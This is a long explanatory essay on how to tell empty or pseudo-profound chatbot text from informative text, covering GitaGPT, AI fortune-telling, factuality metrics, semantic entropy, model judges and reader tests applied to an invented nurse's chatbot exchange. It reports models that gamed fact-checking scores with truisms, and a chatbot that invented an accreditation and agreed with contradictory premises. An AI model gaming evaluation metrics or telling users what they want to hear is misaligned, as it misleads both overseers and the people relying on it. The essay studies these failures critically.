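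Vikas Sahu founded GitaGPT, a free chatbot that answers through avatars of Krishna, the god who gives counsel in the Bhagavad Gita. Sahu says he trusts it because it is based on the word of God, and asks how Krishna could mislead anyone. But the model writes new sentences for each user, and even someone who believes every line of the Gita has no reason to think a model will apply it correctly to a quarrel with a brother. Liz Bucar, a professor of religion at Northeastern University, similarly says that a sacred text needs a community to interpret it.

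Sahu says he gets hundreds of messages about how the service helps people. These messages are evidence that it comforts people, but those harmed by its advice may be less likely to write. Forer's students were also grateful for a sketch, though he had given them all the same one.

### Asking again until the answer suits

In *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It*, Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied AI fortune-telling in China, where people ask models such as DeepSeek to read their palms or interpret the date and hour of their birth. The researchers interviewed 22 habitual users and spent three weeks following 1,842 posts in online communities devoted to the practice.

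Users' trust in a reading depended on what they wanted from it. People who wanted entertainment or comfort accepted readings readily, while those facing a major decision were more cautious and often treated the prediction as one extra consideration. Users liked the convenience and low effort but felt that the AI lacked the spiritual mystique of a human fortune-teller. Many liked having no human listener because they could ask about private matters without anyone judging them. The lack of a human also removes a safeguard, because a traditional practitioner may refuse a request that could do harm, and Ling and colleagues found that these tools could not.

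Many users reworded a question slightly and asked it again until they got an answer that met their expectations. They also posted readings online, where others helped to interpret and confirm them. Suppose that one reading in three is favourable, whatever the person's future holds. Someone who is willing to ask up to five times has a chance of

1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 87%

of getting a favourable one. The reading she finally accepts is then very weak evidence about her future, even if each individual reading had been worth something. If she posts only that one, her friends see a single encouraging prediction and not the four that came before it.

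The fortune-telling user chooses among several replies, much as the nurse chooses among five meanings of one sentence. The user is more likely to notice that she is choosing, because she has to retype the question each time. She may not mind. If she rejects three readings and feels relieved at the fourth, she has learned which future she was hoping for, and some people may use fortune-telling for that purpose. But she would be wrong to then treat the fourth reading as a forecast.

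These interviews are mildly reassuring about whether people take such text as fact, since people said they gave an answer less weight when more depended on it. But the interviewees were all regular users describing their own caution to researchers. Small was also sceptical at first. An interview in her first few days would have recorded that she found her chatbot's claims absurd, but weeks of repetition wore down her scepticism.

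## Whether software can tell depth from emptiness

A program can check every sentence of every reply without getting tired. But tools for catching unreliable text mostly look for falsehoods or signs that a model is guessing, and a vague sentence may contain neither.

### Fact-checkers and the sentences they skip

Automatic fact-checkers usually use a language model to split a text into small claims, then search a source such as Wikipedia for evidence about each one. The text's factual precision is the share of its claims that the evidence supports.

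Suppose eight of a reply's ten sentences are like "You are at a threshold that only you can feel", and the other two correctly give the course's length and price. Software that scores only checkable claims would confirm those two and report a score of 100%. Dividing by all ten sentences would give 20%, but it would also mark a reply down for a greeting or a kind word. The chatbot's reply to the nurse would score 0%, because its only checkable claim, an invented accreditation, is false. If the chatbot had written "Nursing can be stressful" instead, the reply would have scored 100%.

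Models can exploit this. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden that repeated "Biden is a human" ten times could get a perfect score. They found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive statements easily passed 80% without conveying any substantial knowledge. Their remedy gives each claim a weight:

weight = −log P(claim, given what is true of almost any subject of this kind)

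In biographies, claims true of almost any subject include "is a person" and "is famous". This is close to Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measure of content. The software also avoids counting a claim alongside another that entails it, so it doesn't count "Michael Collins was a pilot" separately if the text already names him as Apollo 11's command module pilot.

In principle, this could catch the line about the threshold. If the background list for people thinking of resigning included "she faces a big change", the line would add almost nothing to it. But a person or a model has to write that list, and the software must estimate how likely a metaphor is. Jiang and colleagues built their new test set from biographies, where both tasks are easier.

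Precision also doesn't measure what a reply leaves out. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) compares normal answers with answers that lack key information. On open-ended questions, precision was almost the same for both, at 82.7% and 82.9%, but recall, the share of the expected information that an answer contains, fell from 40.9% to 29.9%. Measuring recall requires a list of what a good answer should cover. The nurse's list might include her savings, what the qualification leads to and whether she could return to nursing, and the chatbot's reply would score zero. That score would show that the reply is useless for her decision, and nobody would have to define emptiness. Recall would be the wrong test if someone had asked for a prayer.

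Tests of fact-checking software tend to leave out sentences that have no clear answer. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) gathered examples from 14 public datasets to test whether models could judge if a document supports a statement. They first had a language model read each statement without its document and discard any it judged ambiguous or unverifiable, which removed about 42% of the examples. Many of these may have been meaningful but missing context, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where nothing shows what "this" is. The filter was reasonable because a test needs right answers, but it means we can learn little from the results about how the software treats text that has no right answer. A verifier with only two verdicts would have to put "What leaves you now was never yours" in the same category as a false statement.

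A third verdict helps only if its meaning is clear. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) reports an audit of 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles that models had written from memory. As the articles moved to more obscure subjects, the share of claims found true fell from 94% to 56%, while the share found false stayed below 2%. The rest were "unverifiable", meaning that the auditors' sources had no evidence either way. An unverifiable claim may still be false, so the figures can't establish the paper's conclusion that the model was not asserting more falsehoods about obscure subjects. The accreditation of a small course could easily fall into this group, but the threshold should not be put there, because no better source would settle it.

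A separate score for checkability would keep the two apart. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) rate articles from 1, for pure opinion or unverifiable rhetoric, to 5, for text packed with claims that evidence could refute. They score the effort of checking separately. They designed the scale to study how misinformation uses up fact-checkers' time, and there a low score makes an article a lower priority, so vague text can go unchecked. Most poems would also score low, so a low score would not show that a text was bad.

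### Asking the same question several times

The fortune-telling users whom Ling and colleagues interviewed asked again until they got an answer they liked. Semantic entropy, a method from Kuhn, Farquhar and their colleagues, uses repeated questions to find out whether a model is guessing. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) sets out the three steps. The software samples several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. In its simplest form the measure is

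H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If all the answers agree, H is 0.

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example from a very small model answering a multiple-choice question. The model gave the wrong answer, D, with almost complete certainty about that letter. But five samples produced D, A, B, D and C, which gives an entropy (H) of 1.92 bits. That was above the researchers' threshold, so their system passed the question to a larger model, which got it right.

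Suppose the chatbot answers the nurse's question five times. If the replies name five different accrediting bodies, H for that detail is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, and the software flags it. The five openings might be "You are at a threshold", "You stand at a turning point" and three more like them. If the software classes them all as having the same meaning, H is 0 and the software doesn't flag them. *HalluScan* (2026) takes low semantic entropy to suggest "factual grounding", but these openings would agree only because they contain so little information.

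Vaguer wording also lowers the score on specific questions. If five answers date the accreditation to 2018, 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021, H is again 1.92 bits. If the model says "a few years ago" each time, H is 0, whether or not it knows the rough date. Merging groups cannot raise the entropy, so a developer who trained a model to keep this score low might end up with a vaguer model.

Nobody seems to have published a test of semantic entropy on vague answers. A program that checks entailment might classify "a threshold" and "an opening door" as different in meaning. It would then report high uncertainty for a poetic reply whose versions do not disagree about any fact. Neither a high nor a low score would show whether the reply had any content.

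The method also misses errors that a model makes consistently, because the model's samples agree. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, which models repeat with confidence. Entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.58, little better than guessing.

### Language models as judges of depth

Another approach is to ask a model to rate how profound statements are. Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, gave GPT-4 and several smaller models the 30 pseudo-profound statements from Pennycook's second study, along with motivational quotations and mundane sentences. GPT-4 ranked the three kinds in the same order as people did, but it rated the pseudo-profound statements higher, with an average of 3.70 on a five-point scale compared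 with 2.56 for people.

GPT-4 also rated the other two kinds of statement higher than people did, by a similar margin, so it was generous with all three but could still tell them apart. Most of the smaller models overrated the pseudo-profound statements in particular. Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step did not help, but showing it a few examples lowered its ratings of the pseudo-profound statements to the human level. This suggests it was using the scale differently from people and could adjust when shown how they used it. One of the smaller models, Llama-2, gave higher ratings after RLHF than before.

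GPT-4 is now several generations old, and there seems to be no published rerun on newer models. The nearest recent evidence concerns literary quality. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), an AFP story, describes tests by Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. He rewrote three plain sentences about a man walking in the rain, using more and more far-fetched vocabulary. OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning switched on. One high-scoring version included "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum".

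Heilig's work had not been peer reviewed, and the story mentions no human ratings of the same texts. Henry Shevlin of Cambridge, who was not involved, doubted that people are so different from the models. Heilig noticed that GPT had begun to call some of his phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspects that OpenAI adjusted it to recognize them. If so, a later model could pass a test on his published examples without being any better at judging new ones.

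These judges respond to structure as well as impressive words. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, found that simplifying the vocabulary of texts lowered a model's quality ratings by only 0.41 points on average, while damaging their structure lowered them by 2.8. This doesn't contradict Heilig's result, because impressive words may still raise the rating of a text with no story, even if a well-structured story can score well without them.

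The wording of the question also affects a model's judgment. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that one small trained judge picked a scrambled copy of a story over the intact version 87% of the time when asked which was more creative. The researchers think it treated "creative" as "unusual". An instruction to pick the "deeper" reply could fail in the same way if a model treated "deep" as "abstract".

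Model judges can also prefer text like their own. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected ratings of 100 stories by people and 100 by models, without telling the raters which were which. Human raters gave the two sets similar scores for creativity, 3.16 out of 5 for the human stories and 3.27 for the models' stories. A model judge gave every model-written story a 5. On the human stories, its ratings agreed most with people's ratings on how detailed a story was, but only weakly.

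### When people disagree about the right answer

All these studies compare a judge with people, which works only if people agree with one another. Liang and colleagues tested whether people agree about the four kinds of misleading language that their AI judge labelled. They recruited 1,200 participants to judge 30 replies. For each combination of reply and kind of language, ten participants decided whether the reply contained it.

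They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If half of all votes are "yes", two random votes differ 50% of the time, and an alpha of 0.18 means that two people judging the same reply differ about 41% of the time. *VEX-Bench* follows the usual convention that agreement is reliable at 0.8 or above and tentative between 0.667 and 0.8.

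| Kind of language | Alpha among people | AI judge matches the human majority | Match after correcting for chance (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 0.18 | 70.0% | 0.41 |
| Paltering | 0.11 | 70.0% | 0.39 |
| Unverified claims | 0.18 | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| Weasel words | 0.03 | 83.3% | 0.21 |

The AI judge did best on unverified claims, where the task is to notice a missing source. It reached 83.3% agreement on weasel words, but the kappa of 0.21 implies that chance alone would have produced about 79%, because one answer was much more common than the other. The low alpha for paltering is unsurprising because the raters saw only the user's question and the reply, not the facts the assistant had left out.

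The majority vote is unstable when raters are divided. Suppose 55% of all possible raters would call a reply empty. A panel of ten, with ties counted as "yes" as in this study, would call it empty about 74% of the time. Two separate panels would therefore disagree 39% of the time, and when they did, even a perfect detector could not match both. Liang and colleagues report that their judge agreed with people whenever at least 80% of the raters gave the same answer, but readers need a detector least in those cases.

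In a second study, 300 people saw the AI judge's verdicts with its reasoning and agreed with 89% to 96% of them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the reasoning probably influenced the raters. It may have helped them notice things they had missed, or its fluency may have persuaded them. Showing some raters an equally fluent argument for the opposite verdict would distinguish between these possibilities.

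Other broad labels are also hard to apply consistently. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), three annotators judged whether texts were "slop", a popular word for low-quality AI writing. Pairs of annotators agreed about as often as they would by chance (a kappa of −0.12 to 0.11), though they agreed more on news articles.

A developer could avoid some of this by predicting how readers' opinions will divide instead of giving a single verdict. A prediction that about half of readers will find a passage empty could be right even where no majority is stable. Researchers could also ask narrower questions, since Moore and colleagues' raters agreed much more about claims of sentience than about grand significance. Raters would probably answer "Could any record or observation show this sentence to be wrong?" more consistently than "Is this empty?", though their answers wouldn't show whether the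 sentence was worth reading.

The origin of a text is a firmer standard, since nobody disputes that a random generator produced "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". But a detector trained on such sentences would learn to recognize that generator's style, which the nurse's chatbot doesn't share.

### What a model's internal states register

A model's internal computations might distinguish deep statements from empty ones even if its ratings don't. Researchers look for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers a model computes as it reads. Finn Charlotte Thomas, a student at the University of Newcastle in Australia, tried this in a 2026 summer project, described in a blog post for the country's mathematical sciences institute, AMSI. Thomas gave Meta's Llama-3 model 600 statements, split equally among literary quotations, pseudo-profound sentences and mundane observations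 such as "Potted plants wilt without regular watering."

The classifier sorted the texts into their categories with 98% accuracy. However, the model's internal states differed mainly by how concrete the language was. Quotations and pseudo-profound sentences lay close together because both use abstract words. The categories were harder to separate in the version of the model trained with human feedback. Thomas concludes that the model has learned how profound writing sounds but not what profundity is.

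This is a student project on one older model, and the evidence for its conclusion is mixed. The classifier separated the quotations from the fakes, so the model's states must differ in some way besides concreteness. That difference could be depth, or it could be the difference in style between a novelist and a buzzword generator. Rearranging the words of real quotations into new grammatical sentences would help tell these apart, because the two sets would then share a vocabulary.

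Probes can do better on questions with known answers. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that probes separated right from wrong answers about common misconceptions with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.92, compared with 0.58 for semantic entropy. Training such a probe requires examples labelled true or false, and researchers could label the sentence about accreditation but not the one about what leaves the nurse.

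### Scoring how much a claim says

The remaining approach scores accuracy and specificity together. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, built software that can keep each claim in a finished answer, replace it with a less specific version or remove it. In their example, the evidence shows that an agreement was signed in Geneva but doesn't support the year in the draft, so the software can drop just the year.

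A claim supported by the evidence scores 1 point in its original form and 0.6 in the vaguer form. An omitted claim scores 0, and an unsupported claim that is kept scores -1. The utility score is the average over all the claims in the draft. The researchers set the software's thresholds on separate examples, so that it would rarely keep an unsupported claim.

They tested it on GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 requests, which contained 11,705 claims. The share of claims that the evidence supported rose from 92.3% to 98.7%, and utility rose from 0.846 to 0.913. Refusing whole answers whenever they seemed doubtful gave a utility of only 0.607, because it threw away much good material.

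Most of the improvement came from deletion. The published totals imply that the software removed 620 claims and made only about 260 vaguer. A version that could only delete claims reached a utility of 0.902, so the option of making them vaguer added about 0.011. That is a real gain, but its small size suggests that GPT-5.4's unsupported claims rarely had a vaguer version that the software could safely use.

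Huang and colleagues warn that the method could be misused to "make weak systems appear trustworthy through vagueness alone". They therefore want developers to report accuracy alongside how much detail the answer kept and how much of that detail the evidence supported. This would expose software that made a precise draft vague, but not a draft that was vague to begin with, because the score measures detail relative to the original wording. Ten supported truisms about career changes would score a perfect 1, higher than any result in the study. The fixed 0.6 also gives "in the 2010s" and "at some point" the same credit as replacements for "in 2019". Weighting claims by how surprising they are, as Jiang and colleagues do, would address both problems wherever someone can estimate the probabilities.

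The software should delete the sentence about accreditation from the reply the nurse received, because even "the course has some accreditation" is unsupported. If it treats the other two sentences as claims, it should find no evidence for them and delete them too, leaving an empty reply. If it leaves them in, as it might a greeting, the nurse would receive a reply that contains no false statements but lacks the one sentence she could have checked.

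## Tests a reader can apply, with a worked example

The nurse can take one sentence at a time and check separately whether it has any content and whether it is true, which is hard to automate. Each question needs its own tests, most of which take a few minutes.

### Four tests for meaning

In *Deeper into Bullshit*, G. A. Cohen looks for bullshit in the text itself, regardless of what its author intended. This suits a chatbot's reply, because the nurse can see the reply but not how the system arrived at it. Cohen is interested in obscure texts that can't be made clear without changing what they say beyond recognition. The clarification test is therefore to restate a sentence in plain words and check whether the claim is still the same.

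The test also applies to a sentence's purpose. Cohen's example is Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. The words are easy to follow, but a reader may doubt that the remark has a point in its context. It can also be unclear why one statement should support another. The nurse may understand "threshold" well enough and still be unable to say why being at one is a reason to resign.

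The negation test, which Cohen credits to Arthur J. Brown, is to add or remove a "not". If the sentence is just as plausible afterwards, the reader hasn't grasped any force in it. For example, "Wholeness does not quiet infinite phenomena" is about as convincing as the randomly generated original. Cohen explains the test by how the reader would react, so it is better to ask whether the nurse would think or do anything different if the sentence were negated. Judging by plausibility alone would also flag some clear sentences. At a station with two platforms, a stranger may find "The train leaves from platform 1" exactly as plausible as its opposite, but would walk to a different platform if told the opposite.

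Truisms pass both tests. "Nursing can be stressful" is clear, and its opposite, "Nursing cannot be stressful", is plainly wrong, but a nurse learns nothing from being told that nursing can be stressful. The swap test catches such sentences by reversing Forer's classroom trick. The reader imagines the sentence addressed to someone else and asks whether it would fit that person just as well. If the sentence is about a course, she swaps in another course.

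To apply the consequence test, a reader asks what would be different if a sentence were false. The test is an everyday version of Popper's requirement that theories be falsifiable. ChatGPT's claim that Micky Small had known her soulmate in 87 earlier lives is clear and precise, but nothing she could observe would be different if the number were 86.

These tests don't give every reader the same result. According to Prospect, Frankfurt replied that Cohen had refused to define "clear", the word on which Cohen's account depends. Cohen accepts that people with different background beliefs will set different standards of clarity, and adds that some of them may be wrong. The nurse doesn't need a definition if she asks for a restatement clear enough that she knows what to look up or ask next.

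### Two tests for accuracy

The obvious way to test a claim is to check an independent source. The board's register is independent, but the course's website is run by people with an interest in the answer, and a second chatbot may have learned from the same pages as the first. If the chatbot cites a page, the nurse should open it. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) warns that a model that gathers and summarizes sources may misrepresent them.

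Readers still need to check a chatbot's answers when it carries an organization's name. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites a case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot. The correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

The other test is to ask again with the opposite premise. The nurse asks "The course is accredited, isn't it?" and then, in a new conversation with any saved memories switched off, "The course isn't accredited, is it?" If the chatbot agrees both times, one of its answers is wrong. She can't tell which, since models sometimes abandon a correct answer when a user objects, so she should rely on neither. If the answers don't contradict each other, that is only weak evidence that they are correct, because models repeat some misconceptions consistently.

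### The nurse's three sentences

Suppose the chatbot in the invented example agrees with both questions about accreditation. When the nurse says she has decided to stay on her ward, it replies, "Staying is a threshold too, and what leaves you there was never yours either."

| Test | "You are at a threshold that only you can feel" | "What leaves you now was never yours" | "The course is accredited by the national board" |
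|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Partly fails: "you face a big change" is clear, but it leaves out "only you can feel" | Fails: many paraphrases, none closer than the others | Passes: the board has approved the course |
| Negation | Fails, unless it only means "you face a big change" | Fails: "was once yours" sounds as wise | Passes: she would react differently to "is not accredited" |
| Swap | Fails: it suits anyone thinking of resigning | Fails: it suits anyone who is losing something | Passes: it is false of many courses |
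| Consequence | Fails: she can name nothing that would be different | Fails: she can name nothing that would be different | Passes: the register would have no entry |
| Independent source | Nothing to look up | Nothing to look up | Fails: the board has no record of the course |
| Opposite premise | Uninformative: the line suits staying as well | Uninformative: the line suits staying as well | Fails: the chatbot agrees with both premises |

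The sentence about the threshold is the least clear-cut because it has two readings. If it only means that she faces a big change, it is clear and true, but she already knows it. If it describes something that only she can feel, the opposite claim, "You have not reached the threshold, and only you can feel that", would be about as convincing. The risk is that she believes the sentence because the first reading is obviously true, but values it for what it seems to tell her on the second.

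The sentence about accreditation passes every test of meaning, but this shows only that it makes a claim that can be checked. A reader who looks in the register will find that the claim is false. The sentence "Nursing can be stressful" is true, as any textbook would confirm, but it fails the swap test. Passing one kind of test is therefore no evidence that a sentence would pass the other.

### False alarms and misses

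A good metaphor can fail the swap test. *Bullshit-sensitivity predicts prosocial behavior*, a study of over a thousand Swedes, used the line "your teacher can open the door, but you have to step in". This fails the swap test because it fits every student, as a proverb should. The failure matters only when a sentence seems to describe one person in particular. The line is still easy to clarify (teaching cannot replace a student's own effort), and it would be much less convincing if it said the student did not have to step in. One of the study's pseudo-profound lines, "the unexplainable touches on the inherent experiences of the universe", does worse because it is hard to clarify and no less plausible with a "not" added.

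An honest statement of doubt can fail the swap test too. "I can't tell from one question whether you would regret leaving" is true for everyone who asks, and it was the best answer the nurse could have received.

Cohen admits that his account seems to condemn good poetry, which may be impossible to clarify. He considers excusing a text because its author offers it as a poem, but then the verdict would depend on the author's intention, which he wants to leave out. He instead counts a text as bullshit only if it can't be clarified and doesn't prompt worthwhile thought. This makes the verdict depend heavily on the reader, since Dalton's friend found a worthwhile thought even in a randomly generated sentence.

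The tests for meaning also miss some bad sentences. Cohen takes an example from David Miller, the confident remark that people now spend much more time thinking about sex than they did a hundred years ago. Its meaning is plain and its opposite is a different claim, but nobody has the records that would settle it. If the chatbot makes a claim like this, the nurse should leave the question open, however clearly the claim is worded.

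### Why the chatbot's own explanation counts for little

A friend who is asked what he meant can usually report what he was thinking. If the nurse asks the chatbot what it meant, it produces more text in the same way as before, and the explanation will probably be fluent whether or not the original line meant anything. A chatbot could write a clear paragraph explaining "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", a sentence that a program assembled at random. The paragraph might even be sensible, but by the clarification test it would be a new claim and would not make the original sentence meaningful.

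Explanations can also make readers too trusting. In a review of studies on how people use AI advice, Blanchard and colleagues report that explanations alone can make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They suggest that an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate, whereas a cited source makes checking easier.

Asking for an explanation is still worthwhile if it produces something to check. If the nurse asks how the chatbot knows that the course is accredited, it might give a registration number, which she could look up. She could also ask it, in several separate conversations, to explain the line about what leaves her. If "what" is her salary in one explanation and her old idea of herself in another, she can't tell from the line itself which is right.

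### Trials on readers

Pennycook and colleagues found that people who reason more analytically tend to give random sentences lower ratings, but this correlation doesn't show that asking someone to reason more carefully would help. Testing that requires a trial in which researchers change what readers see or do.

General warnings have worked poorly. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial in which the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, an intervention that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular falsehoods. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better, helping people catch errors in three kinds of task. By analogy, "This chatbot sometimes invents accreditations for small courses" should help the nurse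 more than "This chatbot can make mistakes."

Moving a warning or printing it in bold may not help much either. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) collected 378 ratings from 52 people who read short paragraphs of advice, and found that a disclaimer's placement made no significant difference to how much they said it had influenced them. Some took a disclaimer about AI as a sign of honesty, which made them more confident. The study is weak evidence, partly because people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer. The paragraphs also contained general guidance rather than planted errors, so people may have been right to trust them.

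Asking people to explain a statement is closer to the clarification test. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Explanatory reflection reduces pseudo-profound bullshit receptivity, study finds*, describes three studies by Shane Littrell, Ethan Meyers and Jonathan Fugelsang. In the first, 136 people rated five pseudo-profound statements and five motivational quotations, explained their ratings in writing, and then rated the statements again. Across the studies, explaining lowered people's ratings of pseudo-profound statements but did not change how they judged scientific-sounding nonsense or fake news.

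This pattern makes sense if explaining a statement mainly tests whether it means anything. Someone who tries to explain an empty spiritual line may notice that she has nothing to write, but she can explain a false headline. Scientific-sounding nonsense is an exception, because a reader who doesn't know the technical terms may not notice that it is empty. Littrell thinks reflection works only when people have some background knowledge or the wording makes them suspicious. He suggests that asking for counterarguments or sources of evidence might have different results.

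Some of the fall in ratings could have come from seeing the same odd sentences again rather than from writing explanations. In the procedure as described, everyone wrote explanations, so there was no comparison group that rated the statements twice without writing any.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested what happens when software makes people think before they accept AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient that had the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, with or without a note on how confident the system was. Others had to choose an ingredient before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

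When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people who were immediately shown its suggestion followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the three groups with an extra step. The extra steps raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the steps undid only part of the harm from the bad advice. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, both groups with AI did better than people without it, and the extra steps made no significant difference.

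People gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on wrong advice. A company that trains or redesigns its chatbot to please users might therefore remove such steps. The nurse can add one herself by writing down what she would do, and why, before she asks the chatbot. It is uncertain whether this would help with her question, because each meal had a right answer and "Should I leave my job?" may not have one.

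Teaching people to think differently has also had some success. Dolan (2025), in *A simple cognitive vaccine can make you more resistant to misinformation*, reports that a brief message in favour of open-minded thinking made people less likely to believe false information. That study was about news, but PsyPost's *Bullshit receptivity associated with poorer metacognitive accuracy and illusory feelings of success* (2023) mentions that training in critical thinking made people less receptive to pseudo-profound statements. Whether such training works is still far from settled, and a later review of the correlations, covered in PsyPost's *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit*, recommends more research.

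No one seems to have tried the negation, swap, consequence or opposite-premise tests with people reading chatbot replies, and none of the trials described here used vague personal advice. A trial would need to mix good metaphors, honest doubts and true claims with lines like the one about the threshold, to check that people had not just learned to reject everything.
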